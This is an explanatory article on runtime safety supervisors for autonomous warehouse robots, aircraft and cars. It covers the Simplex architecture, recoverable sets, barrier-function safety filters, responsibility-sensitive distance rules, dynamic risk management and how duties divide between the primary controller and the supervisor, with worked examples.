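# The role of a safety supervisor within the overall safety concept of an autonomous system

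## What is a safety supervisor, and what is a safety concept?

A safety supervisor is a component of an autonomous vehicle, aircraft or robot that monitors the machine while it runs and can restrict or override its main controller when there is danger. It is one part of the safety concept, which is the full set of design and operational measures that engineers use to keep a system's risks acceptable. How much of the safety concept a supervisor can fulfil is still debated.

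*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) presents a proposal from Amazon Robotics for such a component in a warehouse robot. Negri heads the company's robotics safety centre. The robot carries goods between storage and picking stations at up to 2 metres per second, in halls where people work day and night. A neural network combines the readings of a laser scanner and a depth camera, a path planner chooses the route, and a motion controller turns the plan into movement. Together they form the primary controller, which performs the task (other authors call it the nominal channel, the advanced controller or the doer). A separate program, the Runtime Safety Supervisor, sits above it. Its monitor, which detects danger or error but doesn't act on it, checks for unfamiliar inputs, failing sensors and slow computation. A decision engine can then change the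 robot's mode, slow it down or stop it.

The design starts from hazards, which are states of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. One of Negri's hazards is a robot moving at speed near a person, and the rule against it limits the robot to 1 metre per second within two metres of anyone and 0.5 metres per second within one metre. The rules hold for an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions engineers designed the system for. Here, that is an indoor hall with a structured layout, lighting between 1,000 and 10,000 lux, and at most 40 robots in a zone.

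In Negri's scenario, workers turn up in yellow vests that the training data did not cover. The network misclassifies them with high confidence, so no stop command follows. Engineers call this a performance limitation, meaning that the function works as built but falls short. The supervisor should detect that the input is unfamiliar and slow the robot to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds. Nobody can say yet whether it would do so in a real hall, because Negri's figures are targets, and in March 2026 a pilot with ten robots still had no date.

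For a robot on a flat floor, braking to a halt is usually enough. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its supervisor needs a fallback controller, which is a simpler controller that takes over after an intervention and keeps the aircraft flying. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller tuned for performance alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

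Besides the supervisor, the warehouse robot's safety concept includes zones closed to robots, the cap on robots per zone, a radio protocol that resends an unacknowledged stop command up to three times, and an operator with a manual override. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) uses a closely related term, "safe operating concept", for an abstract view of how a system is meant to stay safe in normal operation, in a sudden rainstorm or after it loses communications. The same machine may need a different concept in a different place. For example, the same humanoid robot can present different hazards in a retirement home than in a factory.

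A safety case differs from a safety concept, which lists what engineers do about the risks. McDermid and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. It is meant to convince a regulator, or anyone else, that the measures in the safety concept are enough.

### Why designers want one

The main reason is that the usual ways of gaining confidence in a component work poorly for learned ones. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives four causes. A network learns from examples, so there is no well-defined specification to check it against. Its workings are opaque, so engineers struggle to trace why it gave a particular answer. Camera images vary in so many ways that nobody can validate the network across the whole operational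 design domain. Networks are also overconfident and can give a wrong answer a high score, so the score is not a reliable sign of error.

Road testing provides limited evidence that a self-driving car is safe. Jackson and colleagues cite a figure of 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that the car has a lower fatality rate than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. A large enough fleet can cover that distance, but if the software changes, the miles already driven no longer count.

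Mathematical proof is the other route, and it takes a lot of work even for ordinary software. Jackson and colleagues report that seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, required about 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work. They doubt that verifying a large neural network is feasible with any amount of effort. This makes what they call a small trusted base attractive. If the critical safety properties depend only on a small part of the code, engineers can focus their effort on that part, and the rest can fail without compromising safety. They must also show that the rest cannot interfere with the trusted part, which takes separate work.

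Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that safety concepts typically have to take responsibility for safety away from the learned channel, because no method yields hard evidence that a network will perform as intended in every situation. They describe several layers of supervision around that channel, some of them complex and perhaps learned as well, with a simple, conventionally built layer as the last defence. Safety depends on this last layer, although the others should ideally be good enough that it never has to act.

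All of this assumes that the last layer can stay simple. On a factory floor it can, because the monitor does little more than compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser detects. Ferreira and colleagues point out that this rule fails on a road, where pedestrians and moving cars require different responses and a plain laser reading does not distinguish between them. Stopping for every object would be safe, but it would make the car nearly useless.

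### The proposal of 2017

The name "Safety Supervisor" in this sense comes from *A Conceptual Safety Supervisor Definition and Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Systems* (Feth, Schneider and Adler, 2017), a paper from Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering. The paper defines autonomy as the ability to act without a predefined specification of behaviour. Runtime verification, an established technique, checks a running program against its specification. But designers turn to AI largely because they cannot write down the right behaviour for every situation, so there is no complete specification to check against. The paper's supervisor therefore assesses risk instead of correctness. If the present situation is unreasonably dangerous, the supervisor has "the final say" over control.

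Feth and colleagues offered a template for building a safety supervisor. Its core is a "Safety World Model" that describes the situation (which objects, with which attributes), predicts how it will develop, and assesses its risk. A risk reduction strategy then selects the countermeasure, and a safety argumentation explains what the supervisor contributes to the system's overall safety. Designers fill each part of the template with an existing algorithm and compare the combinations in simulation before they build anything. The choice for one part limits the choices for others, since a risk measure based on collision probabilities, for example, is no use with a prediction that yields only a single future.

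Their worked example is a platoon of trucks in which a human drives the leading truck and software drives the one behind. The supervisor has one job, to prevent the follower from running into the leader, and it can judge the danger by either of two formulas from ISO 22839, a standard for systems that mitigate forward collisions. The plain time to collision assumes that the relative speed stays constant:

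$$TTC = -\frac{x_c}{v_r}$$

Here $x_c$ is the gap and $v_r$ the leader's speed minus the follower's. The enhanced version assumes a constant relative acceleration $a_r$, again leader minus follower:

$$ETTC = \frac{-v_r - \sqrt{v_r^2 - 2\,a_r\,x_c}}{a_r}$$

With a gap of 20 metres and a follower moving 2 metres per second faster than the leader, the first formula gives 10 seconds until collision. If the leader is also braking harder than the follower, by 1 metre per second squared, the first formula still gives 10 seconds, but the second gives about 4.6. One would expect a supervisor that uses the second formula to work better.

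In the simulation, the trucks without a supervisor kept close together and collided at the end of the run. The supervisor with the enhanced formula prevented the collision but destabilised the follower's controller, and the gap grew so large that it defeated the purpose of a platoon. The plain formula prevented the collision and kept the gap small. This was a single scenario without realistic sensor errors, so it is weak evidence of which formula is better in general. It does show that a supervisor can disrupt the function it protects, and that a designer may not foresee this from the formula alone.

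The framework left several questions open. The standard lets the manufacturer choose the thresholds for warning and braking, and Feth and colleagues only suggested that their framework could help with that choice. They set aside the question of which internal variables a supervisor can observe. They also recognized that a very simple supervisor tends to be too cautious and raise false alarms, but as a remedy they offered only the idea of a simple core inside a more complex outer layer.

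The largest gap concerns the safety concept. The paper's argument for the platoon splits "acceptably safe" driving into three subgoals: the system does not behave unsafely for the situation, the driver takes over when the system cannot cope, and the system creates no situation of unreasonable risk. The supervisor is responsible only for the last. The paper does not work out how much of the overall safety the supervisor is responsible for, or what happens to the argument if another subgoal fails. It calls the role of a supervisor in an overall safety concept a "still open question".

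### Names and powers

Other groups have built similar components under other names. Ferreira and colleagues prefer "safety monitor" and list safety kernels, safety managers, safety bags and emergency layers as alternatives. Asking what the component may do to the primary controller is more useful than relying on its name, because a "monitor" may only signal a problem in one paper but be able to stop the machine in another.

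A component that can only warn is a monitor and not yet a supervisor. ISO 22839 recommends warning the driver while the time to collision is still fairly long, and braking actively once it is short. Ferreira and colleagues object that most studies of monitors for neural networks concentrate on detecting bad outputs, when a safety engineer also needs to know what the system should do next.

A component that can limit the primary controller leaves it in charge but narrows its choices, as Negri's speed caps do. The "safety filter" of control theory often works this way, changing an unsafe command as little as possible. In a review of such filters, Hsu and colleagues (2023) stress separating safety from performance, with one component pursuing the task while another enforces the limits. The French laboratory LAAS-CNRS adds a useful criterion, permissiveness, which is the ability to ensure safety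 without reducing what the system can do. Its framework, *SMOF*, uses safety margins to generate the rules for an independent monitor, so that the monitor can act before the system reaches the dangerous state.

A stronger role is the veto, in which the component checks each proposed action before it reaches the motors or brakes and either blocks those that fail or replaces them with safer ones. "Checker" usually means a component with this role. "Safety bag" is an older name for an external device with a similar role.

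Finally, the component may take over, as in the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, trusted one. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a supervisor for a car that identifies the driving situation and checks it for hazards. If it finds one, a recovery routine takes control until the vehicle is safe again, and then the cycle resumes. A "safety cage" can also involve a person. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), the cage triggers a response that keeps the vehicle operating, perhaps in a degraded mode, and hands a remote human operator any problem the technical system cannot resolve.

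"Run time assurance", common in aerospace, is the broadest of these terms and covers limiting, vetoing and taking over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) combines them in one scheme. The supervisor restricts individual actions of the learned controller for local violations and hands control to a safe controller for more serious problems.

### Fleet monitoring and human overseers

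Two other safeguards often go by similar names. One is the monitoring of a whole fleet over weeks or months. In another of Negri's scenarios, the warehouse lighting shifts gradually from a colour temperature of 4,000 kelvin to 5,500, and the accuracy of the robots' perception falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. The decline may never look like an emergency at any one moment, but it shows up in the accumulated records. A drop of more than 5% in a safety indicator must lead to an investigation within 24 hours. Fleet monitoring thus leads to work for engineers, whereas a run-time supervisor sends a command to the machine within milliseconds or seconds. Negri's supervisor combines some of both, which is sensible but blurs the terms, since it calculates the indicators and also slows the robot when it detects drift.

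"Supervisor" can also mean a person. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* uses the word for the human who oversees a test vehicle, and calls for evidence that this person is alert, can respond in time and can manage the failures that occur. These conditions make little sense for a program. "Human overseer" is the clearer term for someone on board or at a remote desk who watches the system and may intervene. The EU's AI Act also separates the roles. Negri maps human oversight to Article 14 and monitoring after a product reaches the market to Article 72.

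### What remains in dispute

Engineers agree far more on the general design of a supervisor than on how it should relate to other components, such as the primary controller. Schneider and colleagues want safety to depend mainly on a simple last layer. Negri assigns the most urgent task to the robot's own motion controller, which must issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds of the learned perception system detecting a person inside the braking distance. Negri's supervisor handles unfamiliar inputs, drift and degraded sensors. This division may be practical for speed, but it leaves the primary controller with much of the responsibility that Schneider and colleagues would take from it.

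The supervisor's relation to the safety case is also unsettled. A small, verified supervisor would be strong evidence if it covered the hazards that matter, but Jackson and colleagues doubt that conventional supervisors do. Automatic emergency braking, for example, is useful and many cars have it, but it may brake too late to prevent a crash, so in their view it cannot ensure safety on its own.

The *Connected Dependability Cage* relies on a human operator to accept control and responsibility for safety when the system cannot handle a situation itself. Schneider and colleagues report widespread doubt about a similar arrangement in cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. The driver needs time to understand the situation, and current perception systems may not detect problems far enough ahead to allow for that.

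## How does a supervisor decide when to intervene?

A supervisor has to act while its fallback controller can still prevent the accident, which is often well before anything looks wrong. Control engineers make this precise with two sets of states. A state is a list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, such as its position and speed. The safe set contains every state that satisfies the safety rules. The smaller recoverable set contains only the states from which the fallback controller can keep the machine in the safe set from then on.

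Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is still in the safe set. It cannot stop in two feet, so it has already left the recoverable set. (Their tutorial uses other names: "constraint set" for the larger set and "safe set" for the smaller.)

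For a robot that drives straight at a person who is standing still, the boundary is easy to write down. Let $d$ be the gap, $v$ the robot's speed and $a$ the rate at which the fallback controller brakes. Stopping takes a distance of $v^2/(2a)$, so the gap left over after full braking is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The safe set contains the states where $d \ge 0$, and the recoverable set contains those where $h \ge 0$. If the robot moves at 2.0 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², the boundary of the recoverable set is 1 metre from the person. Under full braking $h$ stays constant, so a robot that starts braking inside the recoverable set stays inside it. Engineers call a set with this property forward invariant.

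The recoverable set depends on the fallback controller. A controller that can only brake has a smaller set than one that can also steer around the obstacle, and weaker brakes shrink it further. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the largest set that any controller could achieve with the machine's actual motors and brakes.

A supervisor that waits until the system reaches the edge of the safe set will intervene too late. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, raise this problem with monitors borrowed from ordinary software. By the time such a monitor detects that a physical system is about to break a rule, the system may be unable to avoid breaking it. The last moment at which intervention still works is at the edge of the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the system can still be kept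 safe. In practice, designers trigger intervention a little earlier to leave a buffer. Intervening deep inside the recoverable set interrupts the primary controller when it could have continued its task without harm.

The right size for the buffer depends partly on when people find an intervention a nuisance. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, a system that pulls F-16 fighters out of dives. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

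### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for acting at this edge is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) explains the idea with a sorting problem in which engineers have proved a slow program correct but cannot verify a faster, more complex one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not change, add or delete any. They then check the order in a single pass through the list. If the order is wrong or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list, so the final list is always correct, no matter how bad the fast program is.

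Engineers often have no such test for a steering command, so the monitor in Simplex predicts the state that the primary controller's proposed command would produce. If the fallback controller could still keep the system safe starting from that state, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise the decision logic sends the fallback controller's command to the motors.

If the machine starts in the recoverable set, this loop keeps it there. Every command that passes the check leads to another state in the set. When a command fails the check, the machine does not execute it and so remains in the set, and the fallback controller can keep it there. The argument does not depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues count this as a major practical advantage.

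Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's department, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. However, the system can use those features only within limits. The Boeing 777, for example, should stay within the stability envelope of its older, simpler controller while the newer one is flying it. The aircraft therefore has to forgo any manoeuvre from which the simple controller couldn't recover, even if the new controller could perform it well.

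Sha also requires the simple controller to be protected from the complex software, to run on time, and to work correctly despite all the faults that the designers have assumed. A proof about recoverable sets does not show that any of these conditions is met.

### Computing the boundary in advance or on board

Computing the recoverable set takes one line of algebra for the robot and the standing person, but it can be extremely hard for an aircraft with a dozen interacting variables. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of dealing with this difficulty.

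An explicit monitor relies on a set of recoverable states that engineers compute beforehand. They look for a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative only at recoverable states, and the monitor evaluates $h$ on board and checks its sign. This check is fast, but the methods for finding $h$ do not scale well to complex systems. Engineers often have to accept a set much smaller than the full set of recoverable states, and the supervisor then intervenes in many situations that the fallback controller could have handled.

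An implicit monitor never computes the whole set. It simulates what would happen if the fallback controller took over, and accepts the present state $x$ if

$$\phi(t;x) \in S \;\text{ for all } 0 \le t \le T, \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(T;x) \in B$$

Here $\phi(t;x)$ is the state the machine would reach after $t$ seconds under the fallback controller, $S$ is the safe set, $T$ is the length of the simulation, and $B$ is a small set of states in which the machine can safely remain for as long as necessary. The second condition matters because a simulation has to end, and a path that is safe for ten seconds might lead to a crash in the eleventh. $B$ could be a standstill in a suitable place for a car, a holding circle for a fixed-wing aircraft, or a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

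Auto GCAS is an implicit monitor. It predicts the path of a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up, and starts the manoeuvre when this path, plus a buffer, would intersect the terrain. If the terrain ahead changes, the system needs new map data but no new proof of a recoverable set.

Simulation's weakness is prediction error, which tends to grow with the length of the simulated path. A simulation also checks only a finite number of points, so the machine could in theory leave the safe set between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues consider the approximation good enough for most practical purposes and suggest finer steps or tighter limits where it is not. The two methods work well together, because a larger $B$ computed in advance allows a shorter simulation on board.

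Abate and colleagues go further by letting the primary controller propose its own way back to safety. Their backup controller has a "high assurance region", in which it can always keep the system safe. The primary controller may leave this region if it first submits a sequence of commands that leads back, and if a simulation confirms that the sequence works. The supervisor stores the sequence. If the primary controller's next proposal fails the check, the supervisor executes the stored commands and hands control to the backup controller once the system has returned. A backup controller with a small high assurance region can therefore support a primary controller that operates well beyond it. However, the stored route must remain valid until the system has followed it, and on a road someone may step into it in the meantime. Abate and colleagues extend the method to bounded disturbances, but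 this helps only if the bounds include such a person.

### Replacing the command or correcting it

Simplex switches between two controllers, which can make a machine jerky. Near the boundary the supervisor may brake hard, return control, and then brake hard again as the primary controller heads for the same obstacle. Hobbs and colleagues mention worn actuators and uncomfortable passengers among the consequences. The alternative is a safety filter, which chooses the permitted command $u$ that is closest to the desired command $u_{des}$, subject to a control barrier condition:

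$$\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{des}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

$U$ is the set of commands that the motors and brakes can carry out. The state $x$ changes according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ describes how the machine moves without any command and $g$ describes how the command $u$ affects that motion. As before, $h$ is zero at the edge of the recoverable set and positive inside it. $L_f h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes because of the machine's own motion, and $L_g h\,u$ is the change due to the command, so their sum is the total rate of change of $h$. The designer chooses $\alpha$, a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Under this condition $h$ may shrink, but the maximum rate at which it may do so falls as $h$ approaches zero and reaches zero when $h$ does.

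For the robot, $u$ is its acceleration, and the condition becomes $-v - (v/a)u + \alpha(h) \ge 0$. If the robot moves at 2 m/s and the person is 2 metres away, $h$ is 1 metre. With $\alpha(h) = kh$ and $k$ at 1 per second, the filter makes the robot brake at 1 m/s², half its full braking. With $k$ at 2, the robot may keep its speed but not increase it, and with $k$ at 4 it may still accelerate at up to 2 m/s². A larger $k$ thus makes interventions later and more abrupt. At $h = 0$, the robot must brake fully for all three values of $k$.

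The method fails if the designer chooses a poor $h$. The gap $d$ alone, for example, is a poor choice because a brake command changes the speed first and the gap only afterwards, so $L_g h$ is zero and the filter cannot satisfy the condition by changing the command. Every state in the set must also have a permitted command that satisfies the condition, which again requires that the set be recoverable. Otherwise the optimisation may have no solution when intervention is needed. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a fallback controller for this case, even though a correctly designed explicit filter does not need one.

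They also compared all four combinations in a simulation of a vehicle whose primary controller accelerated towards an obstacle at full power. All four kept the vehicle in similar regions, though the two barrier filters were slightly more cautious because of $\alpha$. Behaviour differed mainly between switching and correcting, while explicit and implicit monitors differed mostly in what the designer had to compute. The system was very simple and had a known model, so the similarity may not carry over to a real vehicle.

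### When the assumptions fail

The calculation so far ignores the time between a dangerous event and the first effect of the brakes. If this delay is $t$, the robot needs a total distance of

$$D = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

In Negri's warehouse proposal, a robot travels at 2.0 m/s, with two possible delays before it brakes, 22 and 180 milliseconds. At an assumed braking rate of 2 m/s², it needs 1.04 metres to stop with the shorter delay and 1.36 metres with the longer one. Suppose engineers assume the shorter delay and set the trigger at 1.1 metres from a person, which leaves a buffer of about 6 centimetres. If the delay then grows to 180 milliseconds, the robot covers 0.36 metres before it begins to brake. It has only 0.74 metres left and hits the person at about 1.0 m/s.

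The supervisor in this example has no logical error. It triggers at exactly the distance the engineers chose and brakes fully, but its proof assumed a faster reaction than the robot has. Other assumptions matter just as much. If the delay stays at 22 milliseconds but a dusty floor reduces the braking to 1.5 m/s², the robot hits the person at about 0.9 m/s. If the brakes work as planned but the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the supervisor has to trigger at almost 2.1 metres.

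One remedy is to include the uncertainty in the model. Hobbs and colleagues add a disturbance $w$ that can take any value within stated bounds, and require the barrier condition to hold for all of them. An implicit monitor then has to simulate the full range of states the machine might reach, instead of a single path. The guarantee covers every disturbance within the bounds, but not those outside them. Somebody still has to choose the bounds, and wider bounds make the supervisor intervene earlier.

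### A distance rule for traffic

On a road, the largest uncertainty is often what other people will do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, handles this by assuming limits on everyone's behaviour. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

$$d_{min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{acc}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{acc}\rho)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}$$

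or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula extends the robot's stopping distance to a moving obstacle. In the worst case the rear car accelerates at $a_{acc}$ until it responds, and then brakes at only $b_{min}$. The last term subtracts the distance that the front car covers while it brakes as hard as the rule allows for, at $b_{max}$.

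For example, if two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, the formula gives a distance of 56.5 metres. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² as well, the distance falls to about 26 metres. Changing this one parameter more than halves the distance, and the formula does not determine which value is right. It also offers no protection if the front car stops faster than $b_{max}$, for example because it hits something.

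### Worst case or present situation

Designers usually fix parameters like these during development, so they have to choose values that are safe in the worst conditions the vehicle may meet. Those values can make the vehicle too cautious for most of its working life. Schneider and colleagues note that human drivers break the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety quite often in ordinary traffic, and that a car that follows them strictly may be excessively cautious without necessarily being safer. *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* (2019) argues that strict worst-case assumptions would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost.

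Fraunhofer IESE's alternative is dynamic risk management, in which the system adjusts its limits to the situation while it runs. Schneider and colleagues divide the work into two assessments. The first covers risks from the surroundings, including the weather, the road layout and how other road users are likely to interact. Their tool for this, SINADRA, uses a Bayesian network, a model that calculates probabilities from factors that influence each other. The second covers what the machine can currently do, given its sensors, its brakes and any other machines it depends on. A planning step then sets parameters such as the maximum speed or minimum distance. If fog makes perception less certain, for example, a truck in a platoon increases its distance from the one ahead.

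The second assessment is easier to make trustworthy. Schneider and colleagues describe a baling machine that takes over the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it, which may come from a different manufacturer. Each machine carries "conditional safety certificates", which specify in simple logic what it can guarantee and under which conditions. When the farmer connects the two, they exchange guarantees, and the baler can set a speed limit that suits the tractor. Safety experts check the certificates in advance, so the machines only need to determine at run time which conditions hold.

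Risk prediction, by contrast, may rely on learned models, and Schneider and colleagues call it an open research question whether safety measures for such models can be as effective as those for conventional software. They accept that parts of dynamic risk management might not meet any safety integrity level, and leave the final responsibility to a simple last layer. If that layer keeps its worst-case thresholds, it will intervene whenever the dynamic layer lets the vehicle drive closer than they allow, and most of the benefit of dynamic risk management is lost. If the thresholds are loosened, the vehicle depends on the dynamic layer to recognise situations in which they are not enough, so part of the safety claim rests on a learned model.

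A dynamic layer that only tightens the limits avoids this problem, but it cannot recover lost performance, which was the reason for adding the layer. For now, the strongest basis for relaxing limits is facts that a conventional program can verify, such as a tractor's certified brakes. Predictions of what a pedestrian will do are a much weaker basis. Even relaxing limits on verifiable facts requires extra engineering and common data formats that manufacturers have mostly not yet agreed on.

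### Checking the mission as well

All these methods check whether the machine can avoid harm. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds a check on whether the machine can still complete its task. A command to skip a required checkpoint, or to take a route that uses too much fuel, may be safe for the next few seconds and still ruin the mission.

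Their supervisor simulates each high-level command for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. At every step it checks the distance to other vehicles, the time to collision and the margin to the edge of the road. It also checks whether the car has stayed out of restricted regions and can still reach the remaining checkpoints and the goal within its fuel budget. If any check fails, the supervisor rejects the command and the fallback controller slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

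Tsai and Hariri tested this in highway-env, a simple driving simulator, running each method 108 times with deliberate faults in the mission commands. The car completed 44% of its missions without a supervisor, and a Simplex supervisor that checked only driving safety did no better. The mission-level supervisor raised completion to 73% and reduced the rate of restricted-region violations from 0.31 to 0.15. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, it raised a learned controller's completion rate from 28% to 75%. Supervisors with no information about the mission predictably failed to detect mission faults, so a more informative comparison is with a monitor that knew the mission rules but checked only the present state. That monitor detected 41% of the faults, but the car still completed only 44% of its missions, which supports the case for looking ahead.

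Lengthening the horizon from one step to four also raised the share of missions the supervisor completed from 52% to 72% and reduced its use of the fallback from about 17 times per run to about 5. Horizons longer than four steps brought almost no further gain. On runs without faults, the supervisor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, with no steady trend as the horizon grew. These percentages are probably unreliable, because the reported success rates are all multiples of one sixth, so there may have been as few as six runs per setting.

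In all 30 failed missions that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback controller took over but could not save the mission, and 24 of them involved a failure of basic driving safety. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the fallback controller is too weak, although detection was late or absent in 9 of the 30. The design of the check may also be part of the problem. It simulates the primary controller's command and tests whether the resulting states are acceptable, but it does not simulate the fallback controller from those states. It therefore does not establish that the fallback controller can recover from them, as Simplex requires.

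There is also a limit to how much of a mission a simple supervisor can check. Abate and colleagues restrict their method to rules that a machine can break at a definite moment, such as visiting places in a set order. They exclude requirements that something must eventually happen, such as reaching a goal with no deadline, because enforcing one appears to be essentially the same problem as designing the controller. Tsai and Hariri's fuel budget avoids this problem by setting a point at which the mission has failed. But their supervisor still has to determine whether a feasible route remains, which is much of the planner's job.

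## Which duties belong to the primary controller and which to the supervisor?

A supervisor that checks more has to do more of the primary controller's job and is harder to trust. Designers therefore have to decide which component must detect and respond to each kind of danger.

### Two channels and four sources of danger

*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presents an architecture for cars whose driver no longer has to watch the road. A primary controller does all the normal driving, and a supervisor takes over if the primary controller fails.

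The division of duties starts from four sources of hazardous events. Hardware can fail at random, for example when a processor burns out. Systematic faults are errors in the design or the code, so every copy of the system has them. Performance limitations can also cause hazardous events, for example when a camera loses a pedestrian in low sun. The fourth source is the operational situation, which covers everything outside the driving computer, from a careless driver in the next lane to a flat tyre.

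The KTH supervisor only has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable state that a system should reach when it cannot go on. Even this takes several different manoeuvres, because a car that simply stops in a tunnel or in the fast lane of a motorway may cause an accident. The supervisor is simpler than the primary controller because a second copy of that controller would not make either copy easier to prove safe. A second copy would keep the car driving if one copy's hardware failed, but a common cause failure could still disable both. If engineers built the two copies differently to avoid this, they would need a way to choose between them when they disagree.

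Törngren and colleagues followed six principles:

- No single failure may disable the whole system.
- If the supervisor fails, the car must go to a minimal risk condition.
- The design should allow manufacturers to trade off cost, safety and availability in different ways.
- The supervisor should be deterministic and transparent, which favours physical models over learned ones.
- The two channels should have no common cause failures.
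- The designs of the two channels should fit together, so that the supervisor takes over whenever it has to and at no other time.

The channels are hard to make both independent and coherent, because the more their sensors and algorithms differ, the more often they will interpret the same scene differently.

The supervisor consists of a monitor, which watches the primary controller and decides when to take over, and a fallback controller, which continuously plans safe manoeuvres so that one is ready at takeover. The primary controller sends the supervisor its sensor status and fault reports, a list of nearby objects with their expected intentions, and its plan for the next few moments. The supervisor also has some sensors of its own. It can send the primary controller a regular "live signal", and if the signal stops, the primary controller brings the car to safety while it still can. This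 is cheaper than a second supervisor, but it only shows that the supervisor is running, since a supervisor with a badly chosen threshold would keep sending the signal.

Törngren and colleagues then set out which channel has to detect each problem while the car is driving:

| Source of danger | Primary controller | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users and surroundings | Yes | No |
| Faults in the brakes, steering or other vehicle systems | Yes | No |
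| Hardware or systematic faults in the primary controller | Yes, through self-checks | Yes, through safety constraints |
| Hardware or systematic faults in the supervisor | Yes, if the live signal stops | Yes, through self-checks |
| Common cause failures | No | No |
| Performance limitations of either channel | Open | Open |

The primary controller deals with traffic. The supervisor has little responsibility for the outside world, and its main duty is to check whether the primary controller is healthy. Neither has to detect common cause failures, so engineers must prevent them during design.

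A good reason to leave traffic to the primary controller is that it can plan for what other road users might do before danger arises. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how designers prepare cars for unexpected events and finds a similar split. Most designs respond to internal faults by switching to a backup once they detect the fault. For uncertain behaviour by other road users, designs increasingly plan for several outcomes at once. If a neighbouring car might cut in, for example, the planner follows a path that suits both possibilities until the other driver's intention is clear. A planner that reacts only after detecting the cut-in has to make a conservative stop. A supervisor that waits for danger has the same problem, because the gentler options may be gone by the time it acts.

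### Internal and external constraints

The KTH supervisor uses two kinds of constraint to decide when to take over. Internal constraints concern the health of the primary controller and the vehicle. If the primary controller reports a critical internal error, the supervisor takes over at once. The supervisor also checks for unreported errors, for instance by comparing the controller's planned path with the car's actual path.

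External constraints concern the driving situation, whatever is happening inside the computer. Driving too close to the car ahead violates one, and so does changing lanes into the path of an approaching vehicle. Törngren and colleagues define the set of acceptable scenarios as

$$ESC = \{\, d \mid \hat{R}(m, \Delta t) < R_{max} \,\}$$

Here $d$ is a driving scenario, meaning the behaviour of the car and its surroundings over time, and $m$ is the part of it the system observes. $\hat{R}$ is the estimated risk over the next $\Delta t$ seconds, and $R_{max}$ is the limit the designers set.

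Internal and external constraints cover some of each other's gaps. The primary controller is too complex for anyone to write an internal check for every possible error, but an external constraint may still catch an error those checks miss, for example when the gap to the car ahead becomes too small. External constraints are also incomplete, since engineers cannot list every dangerous scenario in advance. A general risk estimate, calculated while driving, can cover some of the missing scenarios. Internal checks can also reveal a fault earlier, before it has put anyone in danger.

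Another driver may cut in and leave too small a gap, which violates an external constraint even though the primary controller has made no error. The KTH rule lets the primary controller respond first with its own safety manoeuvre. The supervisor takes over only if the manoeuvre does not happen or an internal constraint fails during it. If the gap becomes too small without such an outside cause, the supervisor treats this as a sign of an undetected error in the primary controller and takes over immediately.

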